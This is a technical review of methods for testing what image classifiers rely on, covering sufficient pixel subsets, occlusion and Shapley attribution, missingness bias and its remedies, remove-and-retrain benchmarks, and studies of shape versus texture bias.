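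Later searches also found small subsets in newer networks. Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025), in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, tested 15 networks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Their tool, ReX, covers combinations of large blocks, splits the blocks that preserve the answer into smaller ones, then adds pixels in order of importance until the original answer returns. The average subset ranged from 5% of the image for one of the ConvNext networks to 25% for Inception-ResNet V2. For the best network from each of five families, the overlap between two networks' subsets ranged from 0.14 to 0.30, where 1 means identical subsets. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) also found that a transformer and a convolutional network often have different sufficient regions in the same image.

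The size of a sufficient set depends partly on the method used to find it. In *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025), the average sufficient set for three networks was about 4% of the image when ReX ranked the pixels and about 14% when LIME, an older method, ranked them.

The two main studies also disagree about whether misclassified images have smaller subsets. Carter and colleagues found that they do, which would make a small subset a warning sign. Kelly and colleagues found that subsets for misclassified images were larger, by about 2.6% of the image. The studies used different datasets, networks and criteria. Carter required a fixed level of confidence, while Kelly required only that the top answer stay the same. Until someone separates the effects of these differences, subset size is not a dependable sign of error.

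It is also unclear whether a small subset is a defect. Kelly and colleagues suggest that the largest networks may be short-sighted or overfitted, but also observe that a network can have a small subset only if it performs well on mostly blank images. Carter and colleagues enlarged the subsets in two ways, by averaging several networks and by blanking out a random fifth of the pixels during training and testing. For ResNet20, the random blanking lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 92.52% to 91.02% but raised it on distorted ones from 69.44% to 75.46%.

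### Redundant cues

Images commonly seem to contain several sufficient subsets, and covering one of them leaves the others in place. *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025) divides images into superpixels (small regions of similar colour) and finds that one image can have several minimal sets of them that each keep at least 90% of the score when the rest of the image is blurred.

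Suppose cue A is a hospital's marker and cue B is a cloudy area in the lung, and a network gives these invented scores:

| Visible cues | Score |
|---|---|
| A and B | 0.95 |
| A only | 0.93 |
| B only | 0.93 |
| Neither | 0.10 |

Covering either cue alone lowers the score by only 0.02, so a sliding patch would produce a map that is almost blank over both cues. Covering them together lowers it by 0.85. Converting the scores to logits does not remove the problem, since the drops are then 0.36 for one cue and 5.14 for both. Kang and colleagues' ratio has the same weakness, because it also leaves out one patch at a time.

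*Explaining by Removing* (2020) attributes the fault to occlusion measuring each region's contribution only when all the other regions are present. The Shapley value instead averages that contribution over all combinations of the other regions. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in game theory in 1953 as a way to divide a team's winnings among its members.

To calculate it, start with every region covered and uncover them one at a time. Each region gets credit for the rise in the score when it appears. If A comes first, it raises the score from 0.10 to 0.93 and gets 0.83. If it comes second, it raises the score from 0.93 to 0.95 and gets 0.02. The Shapley value is the average over all orders, which is (0.83 + 0.02)/2 = 0.425 for A and the same for B. For n regions the formula is

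φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [f(S with i) − f(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S of regions that does not include i, and |S| is the number of regions in S. The fraction in front is the share of orders in which exactly the regions in S come before i.

The two values add up to 0.85, the whole difference between seeing both cues and seeing neither. *AttributionLab* (2023) notes that the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies four conditions together:

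- the values add up to the total,
- interchangeable regions get equal values,
- a region that never changes the score gets zero,
- the values for a sum of two scores are the sums of the separate values.

An exact calculation needs the score for every possible set of visible regions, so n regions require 2ⁿ runs. That is 4 runs for two regions, 1,024 for ten, about a million for twenty and about 10⁵⁹ for the 196 patches of a typical vision transformer. Testers therefore sample random orders, which gives only an estimate. With 196 patches, 100 orders take about 19,600 runs.

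### What the Shapley value hides

Now suppose the network needs both cues, so it scores 0.95 with A and B, 0.12 with either one and 0.10 with neither. Cue A adds 0.02 if it comes first and 0.83 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is again 0.425. But covering the marker would lower this network's score to 0.12, whereas it barely changed the earlier network's score. *InstaSHAP* (2025) explains that the Shapley value divides the effect of an interaction evenly among the features involved, whether they duplicate each other or work only in combination. *MinShap* (2026) adds that a feature can have a positive Shapley value and still be redundant once the others are available.

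An interaction score separates the two cases. *Identifying Important Group of Pixels using Interactions* (2024) obtains it by treating a pair of regions as a single player. With only two cues it reduces to

f(A and B) − f(A) − f(B) + f(neither).

The redundant cues give 0.95 − 0.93 − 0.93 + 0.10 = −0.81, and the cues that work only together give 0.95 − 0.12 − 0.12 + 0.10 = 0.81. A tester with only two cues should report all four scores, since every other number here is calculated from them.

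Petsiuk and colleagues' own mapping method, RISE, is a compromise that needs less computation when there are many regions. It covers random combinations of regions and gives each pixel the average score of the images in which that pixel was visible. If each region is visible half the time, both redundant cues get (0.95 + 0.93)/2 = 0.94, so neither disappears from the map. A third region with no effect on the score would get about 0.73, the average of all four scores. A high value therefore means little until the tester compares it with values elsewhere in the image.

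### Choosing regions, pairs and the number of images

The regions can be grid cells, superpixels, boxes around detected objects or masks that follow an object's outline. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) describes a broad shift from raw pixels towards meaningful units. A grid is useful at the start because it can reveal a shortcut that nobody has listed. But its cells cut across objects, so it measures reliance on a listed feature poorly. A mask over the whole feature works better. It should extend slightly beyond the feature's edge, because a bird-shaped hole still shows the bird's outline.

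Drawing masks by hand is slow. *Hide and Seek* (Tokas, Nair and colleagues, 2026) automates it with a network that matches images with text. For a feature such as "smiling", the method finds the 50 images that match the word best, covers the patches in each image that match it most closely (about 7% of the patches) and averages the drop in the class's probability. In tests on networks that write captions, a tie or a toaster in the picture pushed several networks towards male wording, and a cake or a hair dryer towards female wording.

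Tokas and colleagues then divide the average drop by its standard deviation across the images, to give less weight to features with noisy results. This could hide a shortcut that matters a lot in a few images. A feature that lowers the probability by 0.5 in a tenth of the images and has no effect in the others has an average drop of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.15, so it scores 0.33. A feature with an average drop of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.02 would score higher, at 1. Testers looking for shortcuts should therefore keep the individual drops and inspect the largest.

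Testing all pairs of regions is practical only when there are few regions. A grid of 196 patches has 19,110 pairs, while ten object masks have 45. If there are still too many pairs, those that combine an intended feature with a suspected shortcut, such as the lung and the marker, are the best ones to test first, because a correct answer is most likely to hide reliance on the shortcut when both are present.

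The number of images needed depends on how much the drops vary between images. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) reports an average insertion score of 0.50 for RISE over 100 ImageNet images, with a spread of 0.26 between images. If that spread is a standard deviation, the standard error is 0.026, which is too large to separate two other methods in the comparison that scored 0.27 and 0.28. For the bird classifier, the permitted range for a watermark was −0.3 to 0.3. If D has a standard deviation of 1.0 across images, estimating its average with 95% confidence takes about 45 watermarked images to be within 0.3, and 400 to be within 0.1.

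Finding rare shortcuts takes more images than these averages suggest. If a shortcut appears in 1% of photographs, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of missing it, and a sample of 300 has about a 5% chance. With ten masks, a tester can run each photograph unedited, with each mask and with each pair of masks, which takes 56 runs. For 300 photographs, the total is 16,800 runs, less than half the number that a sliding patch with a stride of 1 requires for a single image.

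## Choosing what replaces the removed part

An image classifier usually needs a number for every pixel, so covering part of an image means putting something else there. Testers often choose black or grey, but no colour means "absent". A grey square has straight edges, corners and a flat interior, and the network processes these like any other pattern. People can see such a square as an object in front of the scene, but a network that never met one in training may treat it as evidence for some class. (A tester who removes part of a network's internal activity also has to put some number in its place.)

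The measured D therefore combines the effect of losing the information with the effect of the replacement, which is called missingness bias. If covering the branch in the kingfisher photograph with a grey patch lowers the margin by 2.0, the patch itself may cause some or all of that drop. The bias can also hide reliance, because a replacement that raises the score for the original class cancels part of the drop caused by losing the information.

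### Mazes and crossword puzzles

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) measured the bias on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. They divided each photograph into 16-by-16-pixel squares and removed the squares in random order, most salient first, or least salient first. They painted the squares black for ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and left out the corresponding tokens for ViT-S, a vision transformer of similar size.

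With half of each image blacked out, the ResNet's answers shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Scattered black squares look somewhat like a crossword, so the network was probably responding to the squares themselves. Its answers also changed quickly when the researchers removed the least salient squares first, so lost information is unlikely to have caused most of the changes. Once a quarter of the image was black, the new answers were largely unrelated to the old ones. The transformer's answers stayed spread across the classes, and when one changed, the new class was usually related to the old one. For example, it classified a partly blacked-out image of a flatworm as a sea slug.

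Other fillings had the same problem. The average colour of the dataset, a random colour for each image and a random colour for each pixel all gave results close to those for black. The bias was smaller with very large patches but still present.

Jain and colleagues then examined how the bias affects LIME, an attribution method. LIME hides many random combinations of regions and fits a linear model that predicts the class's logit from which regions are visible. Each region's score is its weight in this model. They ran LIME with eight replacement colours, including black, white and red. For the ResNet, the top regions under two different colours overlapped hardly more than two random selections would. Removing the top regions also changed the ResNet's answers about as fast as removing random ones. A tester who had used only one colour would have seen a single map, with no sign that it was unreliable.

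### Leaving patches out of a transformer

A transformer can skip a region of an image because its attention layers accept any number of tokens, whereas a convolutional network needs a complete grid of pixels. The tester deletes the tokens for the unwanted patches just before the attention layers. Each remaining token keeps the code that marks its patch's position. If a mask cuts across a patch, Jain and colleagues delete the whole patch, which removes slightly more than the mask covers.

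The main comparison changed both the network and the method of removal, so it cannot show which of the two reduced the bias. A further test, with squares painted black for the transformer as well, suggests that both did. The transformer with black squares was much less biased than the ResNet, and dropping the tokens reduced the bias further.

Kang and colleagues' ratio for finding shortcuts depends on patch dropping, which they describe as true absence. This seems too strong, because the position codes of the remaining tokens show where the gap is, so a transformer could in principle respond to the gap's shape. Inputs with missing patches also differ from the training data if the transformer always received all 196 patches in training.

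### Brain scans that look healthy after masking

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, tested a vision transformer trained to recognise brain tumours. It correctly classified an MRI scan as showing a tumour, but its answer changed to "healthy" when the researchers blacked out patches that were irrelevant to the diagnosis and left the tumour visible. Across the dataset, masking shifted predictions towards "healthy" even when the researchers avoided the central patches, where a tumour was most likely to be. An occlusion map of such a network could highlight harmless tissue, because covering that tissue lowers the score for "tumour".

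To measure the bias, they compare how often the network predicts each class before and after random masking. If q_c is the share of unmasked images that the network assigns to class c, and p_c is the share after masking, the bias is the Kullback–Leibler divergence

Σ_c p_c ln(p_c / q_c).

The divergence is zero if the shares stay the same. Suppose a network labels half of the unmasked scans "tumour" and half "healthy", but labels 20% "tumour" and 80% "healthy" after masking. The bias is 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5) + 0.8 ln(0.8/0.5), or about 0.19.

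This measure only compares totals, so the bias would be zero if masking changed 30 answers from "tumour" to "healthy" and 30 others from "healthy" to "tumour". It also counts some reasonable changes as bias, because "healthy" may be the best answer for what is left of an image when random masking covers the tumour.

To correct the bias, Sridhar and colleagues leave the network alone and adjust its logits with a method called MCal. If z is the list of logits for a masked image, the corrected list is

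R(z) = Wz + b,

where W is a table of weights and b is a list of constants. The method fits W and b on pairs of masked and unmasked images so that the corrected logits for the masked image favour the class that the network predicted for the unmasked one. For example, suppose masking leaves a scan with a logit of 1.6 for "tumour" and 2.0 for "healthy". If masking typically raises the "healthy" logit by 1.5, the correction can subtract 1.5 from it, and "tumour" wins by 1.6 to 0.5.

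With four classes, the correction has only 20 adjustable numbers, and the fitting problem is convex, so any minimum the procedure finds is the best possible. Because the bias depends on how much of the image is missing, the researchers recommend a separate correction for each masked fraction. With 1,000 classes, the correction would have about a million numbers and could overfit. To prevent this, the researchers suggest penalising large weights or letting each class's logit affect only its own correction.

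On chest X-rays, the average bias was 0.170 for the uncorrected network with black patches. The alternatives gave these results:

| Remedy | Remaining bias |
|---|---|
| Average pixel colour instead of black | 0.097 |
| Transformer that ignores the missing patches | 0.150 |
| Retraining on masked images | 0.027 |
| MCal | 0.009 |

Retraining did better than MCal on the brain scans. Sridhar and colleagues also found that using the same correction regardless of how much of the input was masked typically did worse than retraining.

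The result for the transformer that ignores missing patches is hard to reconcile with Jain and colleagues' finding that dropping patches removed the shift in classes on ImageNet. One possible reason is that "no disease" is the right answer for an X-ray whose diseased part is missing, while ImageNet has no equivalent class. If so, part of the 0.150 reflects correct predictions rather than bias.

The same uncertainty affects MCal because it treats every change of answer as an error, even when the answer changes because the mask covered the disease. It may therefore reduce a D that correctly measures reliance. A tester can lower this risk by fitting the correction only on masks that leave the intended feature and any suspected shortcut visible. The correction could then remove the effect of black patches without also undoing the effect of removing the feature.

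### Retraining after removal

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) argues that a replacement value carries no information only if the network has learned this in training. Its method, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), is meant to grade attribution maps. ROAR computes a map for every training and test image, replaces the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour, trains networks from scratch on the altered training images, and measures their accuracy on the altered test images. If the maps are good, accuracy should fall steeply.

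A control with randomly chosen pixels shows how much retraining matters. A ResNet-50 classified 76.68% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly. When researchers replaced a random 90% of the pixels, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. New networks trained on such images reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore still held enough information for fairly accurate classification, and most of the original fall occurred because the altered images were unlike those the first network was trained on.

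They also built artificial data with 16 input values, of which only four carried information about the answer, and ranked these four last. Without retraining, accuracy fell soon after they began removing the useless values, so this worst possible ranking looked informative. With retraining, accuracy did not fall until they started removing the four useful ones.

The main objection to ROAR is that the retrained network is no longer the network under test. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. If accuracy does not fall, that is much weaker evidence that the original network did not use those pixels. For example, a tester might take a network that diagnoses COVID-19 mainly from the side marker, remove the marker from every image, and retrain. The new network could use the patient's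 shoulders or the edges of the image instead and be just as accurate. The tester might then wrongly conclude that the original network did not rely on the marker.

ROAR therefore mostly measures what the data can predict without the removed part. *GANMEX* (2020) similarly argues that ROAR indicates how well a method finds the dataset's key features and is less informative about one particular network. ROAR is still useful to developers who plan to delete a shortcut from the training data and want to know how much accuracy they would lose.

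Developers can avoid the objection by training the network they will use on partly masked images. Jain and colleagues trained a ResNet with a random half of the patches blacked out, which greatly reduced the bias. The regions LIME ranked highest then affected the network's answers more than random regions did. The same training made little difference to the transformer with dropped patches. Only people who control the training can do this, and they must do it before the test.

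### Filling pixels from their neighbours

Retraining also creates a new problem, because the shape or position of the removed area can reveal the answer. Suppose the task is to say whether an object is on the left or the right of an image, and a good map leads the tester to remove exactly the object. A retrained network can still answer correctly from the position of the hole, so the good map gets a bad score because accuracy stays high.

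Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, showed how large this effect can be. They trained a network on masks made from CIFAR-10 photographs, without any pixel values. Its accuracy reached almost 80% for one type of attribution map, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full photographs. This also supports the suspicion that the networks Carter and colleagues trained on 5% of the pixels could infer the answer from the pixels' arrangement.

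Rong and colleagues describe the leak using mutual information, written I, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. If x′ is the altered image, C the class and M the mask, then

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′).

The left side largely determines how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which the tester wants to measure, and the second is the information in the mask's shape. The third is the information the mask would add to what the altered image already shows. When the replacement is a fixed colour, the altered image already shows where the mask is, so the third term is close to zero and the left side includes the full leak from the mask's shape.

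The remedy is to make the filled pixels hard to detect. Rong and colleagues set each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, plus a little noise. The four neighbours that share a side with the pixel each have a weight of 1/6, and the four diagonal ones each have a weight of 1/12. If the side neighbours all have a brightness of 0.6 and the diagonal ones 0.3, the missing pixel gets 4 × 0.6/6 + 4 × 0.3/12 = 0.5 before the noise. If some neighbours are missing too, the method solves the equations for all the missing pixels together.

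Their test, ROAD ("remove and debias"), uses this new filling and skips retraining. To check whether retraining was still necessary, they ranked eight attribution methods with and without it and measured the rank correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the same order, and about 0 means unrelated orders. When they removed the most important pixels first, the correlation was 0.15 with a fixed colour and 0.84 with the new filling. When they removed the least important first, switching from the fixed colour to the new filling raised it from 0.09 to 0.94. ROAD took 33 seconds per attribution method, while ROAR took about 65 minutes.

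ROAD thus avoids the objection that the tester is examining a different network. But these correlations concern how attribution methods are ranked, so they do not show that D is unbiased for a single feature. The filling also works best for scattered pixels. If the tester removes a whole bird, most of the missing pixels have no known neighbours, so the hole is filled with a smooth blend of the surrounding colours.

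*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) reports a weakness that ROAR and ROAD share. Blurring an attribution map before using it to choose which pixels to remove cannot add information about the network, because blurring uses only the map. Yet it improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons for ROAR and 78 of 81 for ROAD.

The likely reason is that a blurred map selects connected areas, and removing a connected area destroys more information than removing the same number of scattered pixels. When Song and colleagues removed half of each bird photograph, retrained networks were 71% accurate if the removed half was individual pixels chosen at random, but only 28% accurate if it was a single random rectangle. The random control patches should therefore match each feature in shape as well as size, since a compact feature may have a larger D than a scattered one simply because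 of its shape.

### Comparing the replacements

| Replacement | What it preserves | What it adds | When to prefer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant colour | Only the outline of the covered part | A flat area with sharp edges | A quick first search, or a network trained with such patches |
| Blur | Rough colours and large shapes | An unusually smooth area | Testing reliance on fine detail |
| Noise | At most the average colour | A strong, fine texture | Checking a result from a constant colour |
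| Inpainting by a generative model | The surrounding scene and a natural appearance | Invented content | Removing an object from its background |
| Patch dropping | All the other patches, unchanged | A gap in the positions | Transformers whose code the tester can change |
| Matched real image | A real scene | Any other difference between the two images | A final test of one listed feature |

Blur reduced the ResNet's bias in Jain and colleagues' tests but did not remove it, and the researchers could still roughly recognise the contents of completely blurred photographs. A small D after blurring may therefore mean only that the blurred version still contains enough of the feature for the network to use.

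Inpainting fills the hole using a generative model, a network that produces realistic images. Some evidence suggests that realistic replacements help. In a ROAR test, *GANMEX* compared occlusion and other attribution methods using either generated images or plain zeros as the replacement, and occlusion with generated images did best overall. The main risk is that the model restores what the tester removed. Given a bird-shaped hole above a river, it may paint another kingfisher, and D would then be close to zero even for a network that relies entirely on the bird. The tester should look at the filled images, generate several fillings for each hole and average the results.

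A matched pair is two inputs that differ as little as possible except in the feature under test. For the bird classifier, a fixed camera could photograph the branch just before and just after the kingfisher lands. Such pairs avoid artificial pixels, but they are hard to collect, and the light or the water may change between photographs. Copying a region from another image is easier but can leave a visible seam, so the tester should also copy in a region without the feature as a control.

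### Repeating the test with another replacement

Anyone who can run the network can check for missingness bias by repeating the test with two or three replacements and comparing the order of the features. Suppose the bird classifier gives these invented values of D:

| Removed part | Grey | Filled from neighbours | Generated filling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole bird | 5.6 | 4.9 | 4.7 |
| River and branch | 2.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
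| Watermark | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

With every replacement, the bird ranks first and the watermark is well above its limit of 0.3, so the network fails the watermark condition. The order of the background and the watermark depends on the replacement. The background's score of 2.6 with grey probably comes mostly from the grey area itself. The background's limit was 1.0, so a tester who used only grey would have wrongly failed the network on that condition.

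The tester should also record which class the network predicts after each removal. If it then labels photographs of kingfishers, trucks and pizzas all as "crossword puzzle", the replacement probably caused those predictions.

Agreement between replacements on the order of the features is stronger evidence when the replacements have different faults. Black, grey and white squares all have the same sharp edges, so a network that responds to edges could produce the same misleading order with all three. A better set is a grey square, a generated filling and, for a transformer, a dropped patch. If the order changes from one replacement to another, the tester should report the range of D for each feature and use matched pairs for any feature whose range spans the permitted limit.

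## Testing shape, texture, colour and background

A tester can mask a kingfisher's bill, but masking can't isolate texture, colour or overall shape, because these extend across the whole object. The tester has to change them everywhere at once, in one of two ways. In a cue conflict, the tester makes two features indicate different classes to see which has more influence on the network's prediction. In suppression, the tester weakens one feature across the image, keeps the others as intact as possible, and measures reliance by the drop in accuracy.

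One network can get very different results on the two tests. Suppose a cat's shape adds 3 to a network's logit for "cat" and a cat's texture adds 4. The same holds for every other animal, and no wrong class gets more than 2 in an ordinary photograph. Given a cat's outline filled with elephant skin, the network answers "elephant" by 4 to 3, and it would follow the texture in every such image. In an ordinary photograph of a cat, though, the logit for "cat" is 7. Removing the texture leaves 3 and removing the shape leaves 4, and either is enough to win. The network always prefers texture, yet its accuracy survives the complete loss of texture. (D would be 4 for texture and 3 for shape, but the suppression studies described here report accuracy.)

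### The claim that networks prefer texture

The claim goes back to Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (CNNs are convolutional neural networks). They first reduced photographs to black silhouettes or edge drawings, which networks recognised far less well than people did. But the networks' training had included no such images, so the result could be missingness bias affecting the whole image. They used cue conflict to get around this problem, because the mixed images stay closer to natural photographs.

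The team used 160 photographs of objects and 48 of textures, such as elephant skin, from 16 everyday categories. All four networks tested classified all of them correctly. The team then combined these photographs into 1,280 cue-conflict images using style transfer, a technique that repaints one image with the local patterns of another. People saw each image for 300 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern meant to limit feedback processing in the brain, and then clicked on one of 16 icons.

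The shape score is n_s/(n_s + n_t), where n_s is the number of answers that match the shape and n_t is the number that match the texture. People scored 95.9%, AlexNet 42.9%, GoogLeNet 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%.

This preference for texture depends on the training images, not just the architecture. Geirhos and colleagues repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, and a ResNet-50 trained on the repainted images had a shape score of 81%. They also tested a version of ResNet-50 that can only use patches of 9 by 9 pixels. Its top five answers included the right class for 70.0% of ordinary ImageNet photographs, but for only 10.0% of the repainted images when it was trained and tested on those. Training on ordinary ImageNet photographs therefore does little to make a network learn the overall shape of an object.

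### Objections to cue conflict

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) raises three objections to the method. First, the texture images also contain colour and small pieces of outline, and one of the "textures" consists of many bottles side by side. Second, style transfer paints the texture over the background as well as the object, so the texture's class gets far more of the image than the shape's class does. Third, the icons people clicked on were silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape.

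They also object that the design leaves out colour and treats the most conspicuous feature as the one a network depends on.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that many cue-conflict images are hard to recognise. They asked 88 people to name the shapes or the textures and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.73 for shapes and 0.29 for textures. Convolutional networks choosing among all their classes named the shape in 4% of the images and the texture in 21%. Most of their answers therefore matched neither, and the shape score discards these.

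The score is a ratio, so it also doesn't show how well a network uses either feature. A network that correctly identifies 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that identifies 80% and 20%. Kim and colleagues therefore made new images that show one feature at a time, using ten classes that people recognise by shape and ten that they recognise by texture. For each image, they divide 1 by the rank of the correct class among all the network's classes. Ranks of 1 and 4 on two images, for example, give an average of (1 + 0.25)/2 = 0.625. They calculate this average separately for shape and texture, then compare the two.

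Texture's share for a ResNet-50 was 0.49 on the new images and 0.77 on the old ones. This supports the complaint about balance, but 0.49 isn't the network's true preference either. The researchers chose classes and images so that both features would be about equally recognisable, and a different choice would change the number. Their images also contain no conflict between the features, so they test whether each feature is sufficient, not which one the network uses when the two disagree.

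### Suppressing one feature at a time

Burgert's team replaced the conflict with suppression, using two edits for each feature:

| Feature | Main edit | Alternative edit |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | Cut the image into a grid and shuffle the patches | Rotate each patch in place |
| Texture | Bilateral filter, which smooths fine detail but largely keeps edges | Gaussian blur |
| Colour | Convert to greyscale | Swap the colour channels |

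The grid size determines which kind of shape the shuffle destroys. A 3 by 3 grid cuts a standard 224-pixel image into patches about 75 pixels wide. Parts such as a dog's head can stay intact, but the arrangement of the whole body is lost, so the researchers call this suppression of global shape. A 6 by 6 grid has patches about 37 pixels wide and breaks up the parts too, which they call suppression of local shape.

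To check that each edit removes the right thing, they measured 800 images before and after. Their texture score averages two measures of fine detail, and their shape score averages two measures of how well the edges match those of the original:

| Edit | Texture kept | Shape kept |
|---|---|---|
| Bilateral filter | 52% | 80% |
| Gaussian blur | 35% | 66% |
| Shuffle, 6 by 6 | 100% | 18% |
| Rotation, 6 by 6 | 100% | 29% |

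The edits mostly affect the features they target, but not equally strongly. The bilateral filter leaves about half the texture, while the shuffle leaves less than a fifth of the shape. The texture score is also capped at 100%, so it would not register any fine detail that the shuffle adds.

The shuffle also adds straight edges where unrelated patches meet. As a control, Burgert and colleagues copied only these edges onto the unshuffled image. With an 8 by 8 grid, the edges alone reduced a standard ResNet50 to 54% of its original accuracy, and the full shuffle reduced it to 7%. For a ResNet50 with a modern training recipe, the figures were 55% and 34%. The researchers correctly conclude that the edges do not explain the whole effect. But for the modern ResNet50, the edges could account for about two thirds of it (45 of the 66 points lost), although the copied edges also interrupt the object's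 outline a little.

### People and networks on the same images

For the main comparison, the team chose 50 ImageNet photographs in each of 16 categories. Twenty people each saw one version of every photograph, either the original or one with global shape, local shape, texture or colour suppressed. Each image appeared for 200 milliseconds, again followed by noise. To avoid the problem with the icons, the team had people choose from an alphabetical grid of category names. They could also answer "not clear".

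The table gives accuracy on suppressed images as a percentage of accuracy on the originals. ConvNeXtV2 is a recent convolutional network, ViT is a vision transformer, and this version of CLIP is also a transformer.

| | Global shape | Local shape | Texture | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet50, standard training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
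| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| EfficientNet | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
| ViT | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The standard ResNet50 kept 80% of its accuracy without most of the fine texture but only 28% without local shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks are not inherently biased towards texture and mainly rely on local shape. They suggest that the texture bias found in cue-conflict tests was actually this reliance on local shape. The wrinkles in elephant skin, for example, are small contours as well as texture. If so, the two studies disagree less than their titles imply. In both, the standard network depends heavily on small-scale structure, and in the later study it still performs fairly well without the object's overall arrangement.

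With a modern training recipe, the same architecture kept 62% under local shape suppression, up from 28%, so training matters a great deal. However, the recipe includes pasting pieces of one photograph into another and erasing random rectangles. The gain may simply come from training on images with cuts in them, as Burgert and colleagues acknowledge. An elaborate recipe also doesn't guarantee a high figure, since EfficientNet had one and kept only 24%.

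The gap between people and the best networks depends partly on scoring. The team counted a network's answer as correct only if the network gave the right category a probability above 0.5. When they accepted the most probable category instead, ConvNeXtV2 kept 74.8% under local shape suppression, almost the same as people. The order of the features stayed the same for all three networks they rescored.

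The choice of photographs may also matter. For most categories, the researchers picked the images that a ResNet50 classified most confidently. The top class scores far above the others on such images, so a network could lose a lot of evidence before its answer changed.

### Making the damage comparable

The comparison between 28% and 80% assumes that shuffling and filtering do equal damage. In July 2026, Jiang, Luo and colleagues pointed out in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* that this need not be true. If one edit destroys more of the information that distinguishes a cat from a dog, accuracy will fall further under that edit whatever the network relies on. The shape and texture scores cannot show whether the damage is equal, because they measure properties of the image rather than of the categories. For example, moving an image sideways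 by five pixels sharply lowers the shape scores but leaves the cat just as recognisable.

Their remedy is to measure how far apart the categories remain after each edit. They describe every image with fixed, hand-designed measurements of its patterns, without using a neural network. From the unedited images they find up to 15 combinations of these measurements that best separate the 16 categories. They then place the edited images in the same space and calculate

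J = S_B / S_W,

where S_B is the spread between the averages of the categories and S_W is the spread of images within their own categories. The damage done by an edit, which they call the Semantic Degradation Index, is

SDI = 1 − J_edited / J_original.

Suppose the original images have S_B = 60 and S_W = 20, so J = 3. Blurring lowers S_B to 30 and leaves S_W at 20. Distorting the shapes lowers S_B to 45 and raises S_W to 30. Both edits give J = 1.5 and an SDI of 0.5. If a network then keeps 60% of its accuracy under the blur and 75% under the distortion, this suggests it relies more on texture than on shape.

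At similar SDI values, all five convolutional networks kept less accuracy under blur than under distortion, which reverses the conclusion of Burgert's team.

Jiang and colleagues also changed the edits, so the calibration may not have caused the reversal. They suppressed texture with Gaussian blur and replaced the shuffle with grid distortion, which bends the image smoothly without cutting it. In a pilot study at one setting of each edit, without any matching, four of the five networks already did worse under blur than under distortion. ResNet50 kept 64% under blur and 72% under distortion. Burgert's team had found a similar pattern with blur and with their bilateral filter, so the new shape edit seems the more likely cause. Applying the calibration to the original shuffle and filter would help separate the two explanations.

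The SDI's measurements depend on where in the image each pattern appears, so bending an object may lower J even when the object is still easy to recognise. Distortion would then look more destructive than it is, and comparing it with a blur that is equally destructive by the SDI would exaggerate the reliance on texture. The researchers obtained broadly similar trends with three other measures of separation, and they limit their conclusion to the edits, networks, images and measurements they used.

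For now, the answer to whether standard convolutional networks rely more on shape or texture depends on how the tester removes each one. Comparing two networks on the same edited images is more reliable, because both lose the same information. The difference between the two ResNet50s under the shuffle is an example, though familiarity with cut-up images may also affect it. Developers therefore don't need the calibration to find out whether a new version relies less on texture than the old one.

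### Photographs, medical images and remote sensing

Suppression also works on images that have no obvious "shape of one class, texture of another", such as tissue samples. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet50s on five datasets from each of three fields. Since the datasets have different numbers of classes, they rescaled accuracy as

(A_suppressed − A_chance) / (A_original − A_chance).

With ten classes, a fall from 90% to 50% gives (50 − 10)/(90 − 10) = 0.5.

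On ordinary photographs, the networks depended most on local shape, and removing colour or fine texture usually reduced accuracy only slightly. Medical networks depended more on colour, which makes sense for stained tissue, blood cells and skin. The exception was chest X-rays, which have no colour to remove. Texture mattered for the tissue and blood images but hardly for the retina and skin images. Remote-sensing networks, which classify land from above, relied on texture more than the other networks did, perhaps because fields and housing estates look like repeating patterns. They also lost a good deal of accuracy without colour.

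The same filter can remove more useful information from a satellite image than from a photograph of a dog, so these differences reflect the tasks as much as the networks. Some of the medical results also come from inaccurate networks, such as the one for retinas, which had an average accuracy of only 44% across its classes. Pretraining on ImageNet shifted the remote-sensing results somewhat towards shape.

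A network may also rely on different features for different classes, and an average over the dataset can hide this. Among ImageNet's 1,000 classes, 88% depended more on local shape than on texture, but classes such as zebras, corn and spider's webs depended unusually little on local shape. A developer should therefore check the intended features for each class separately.

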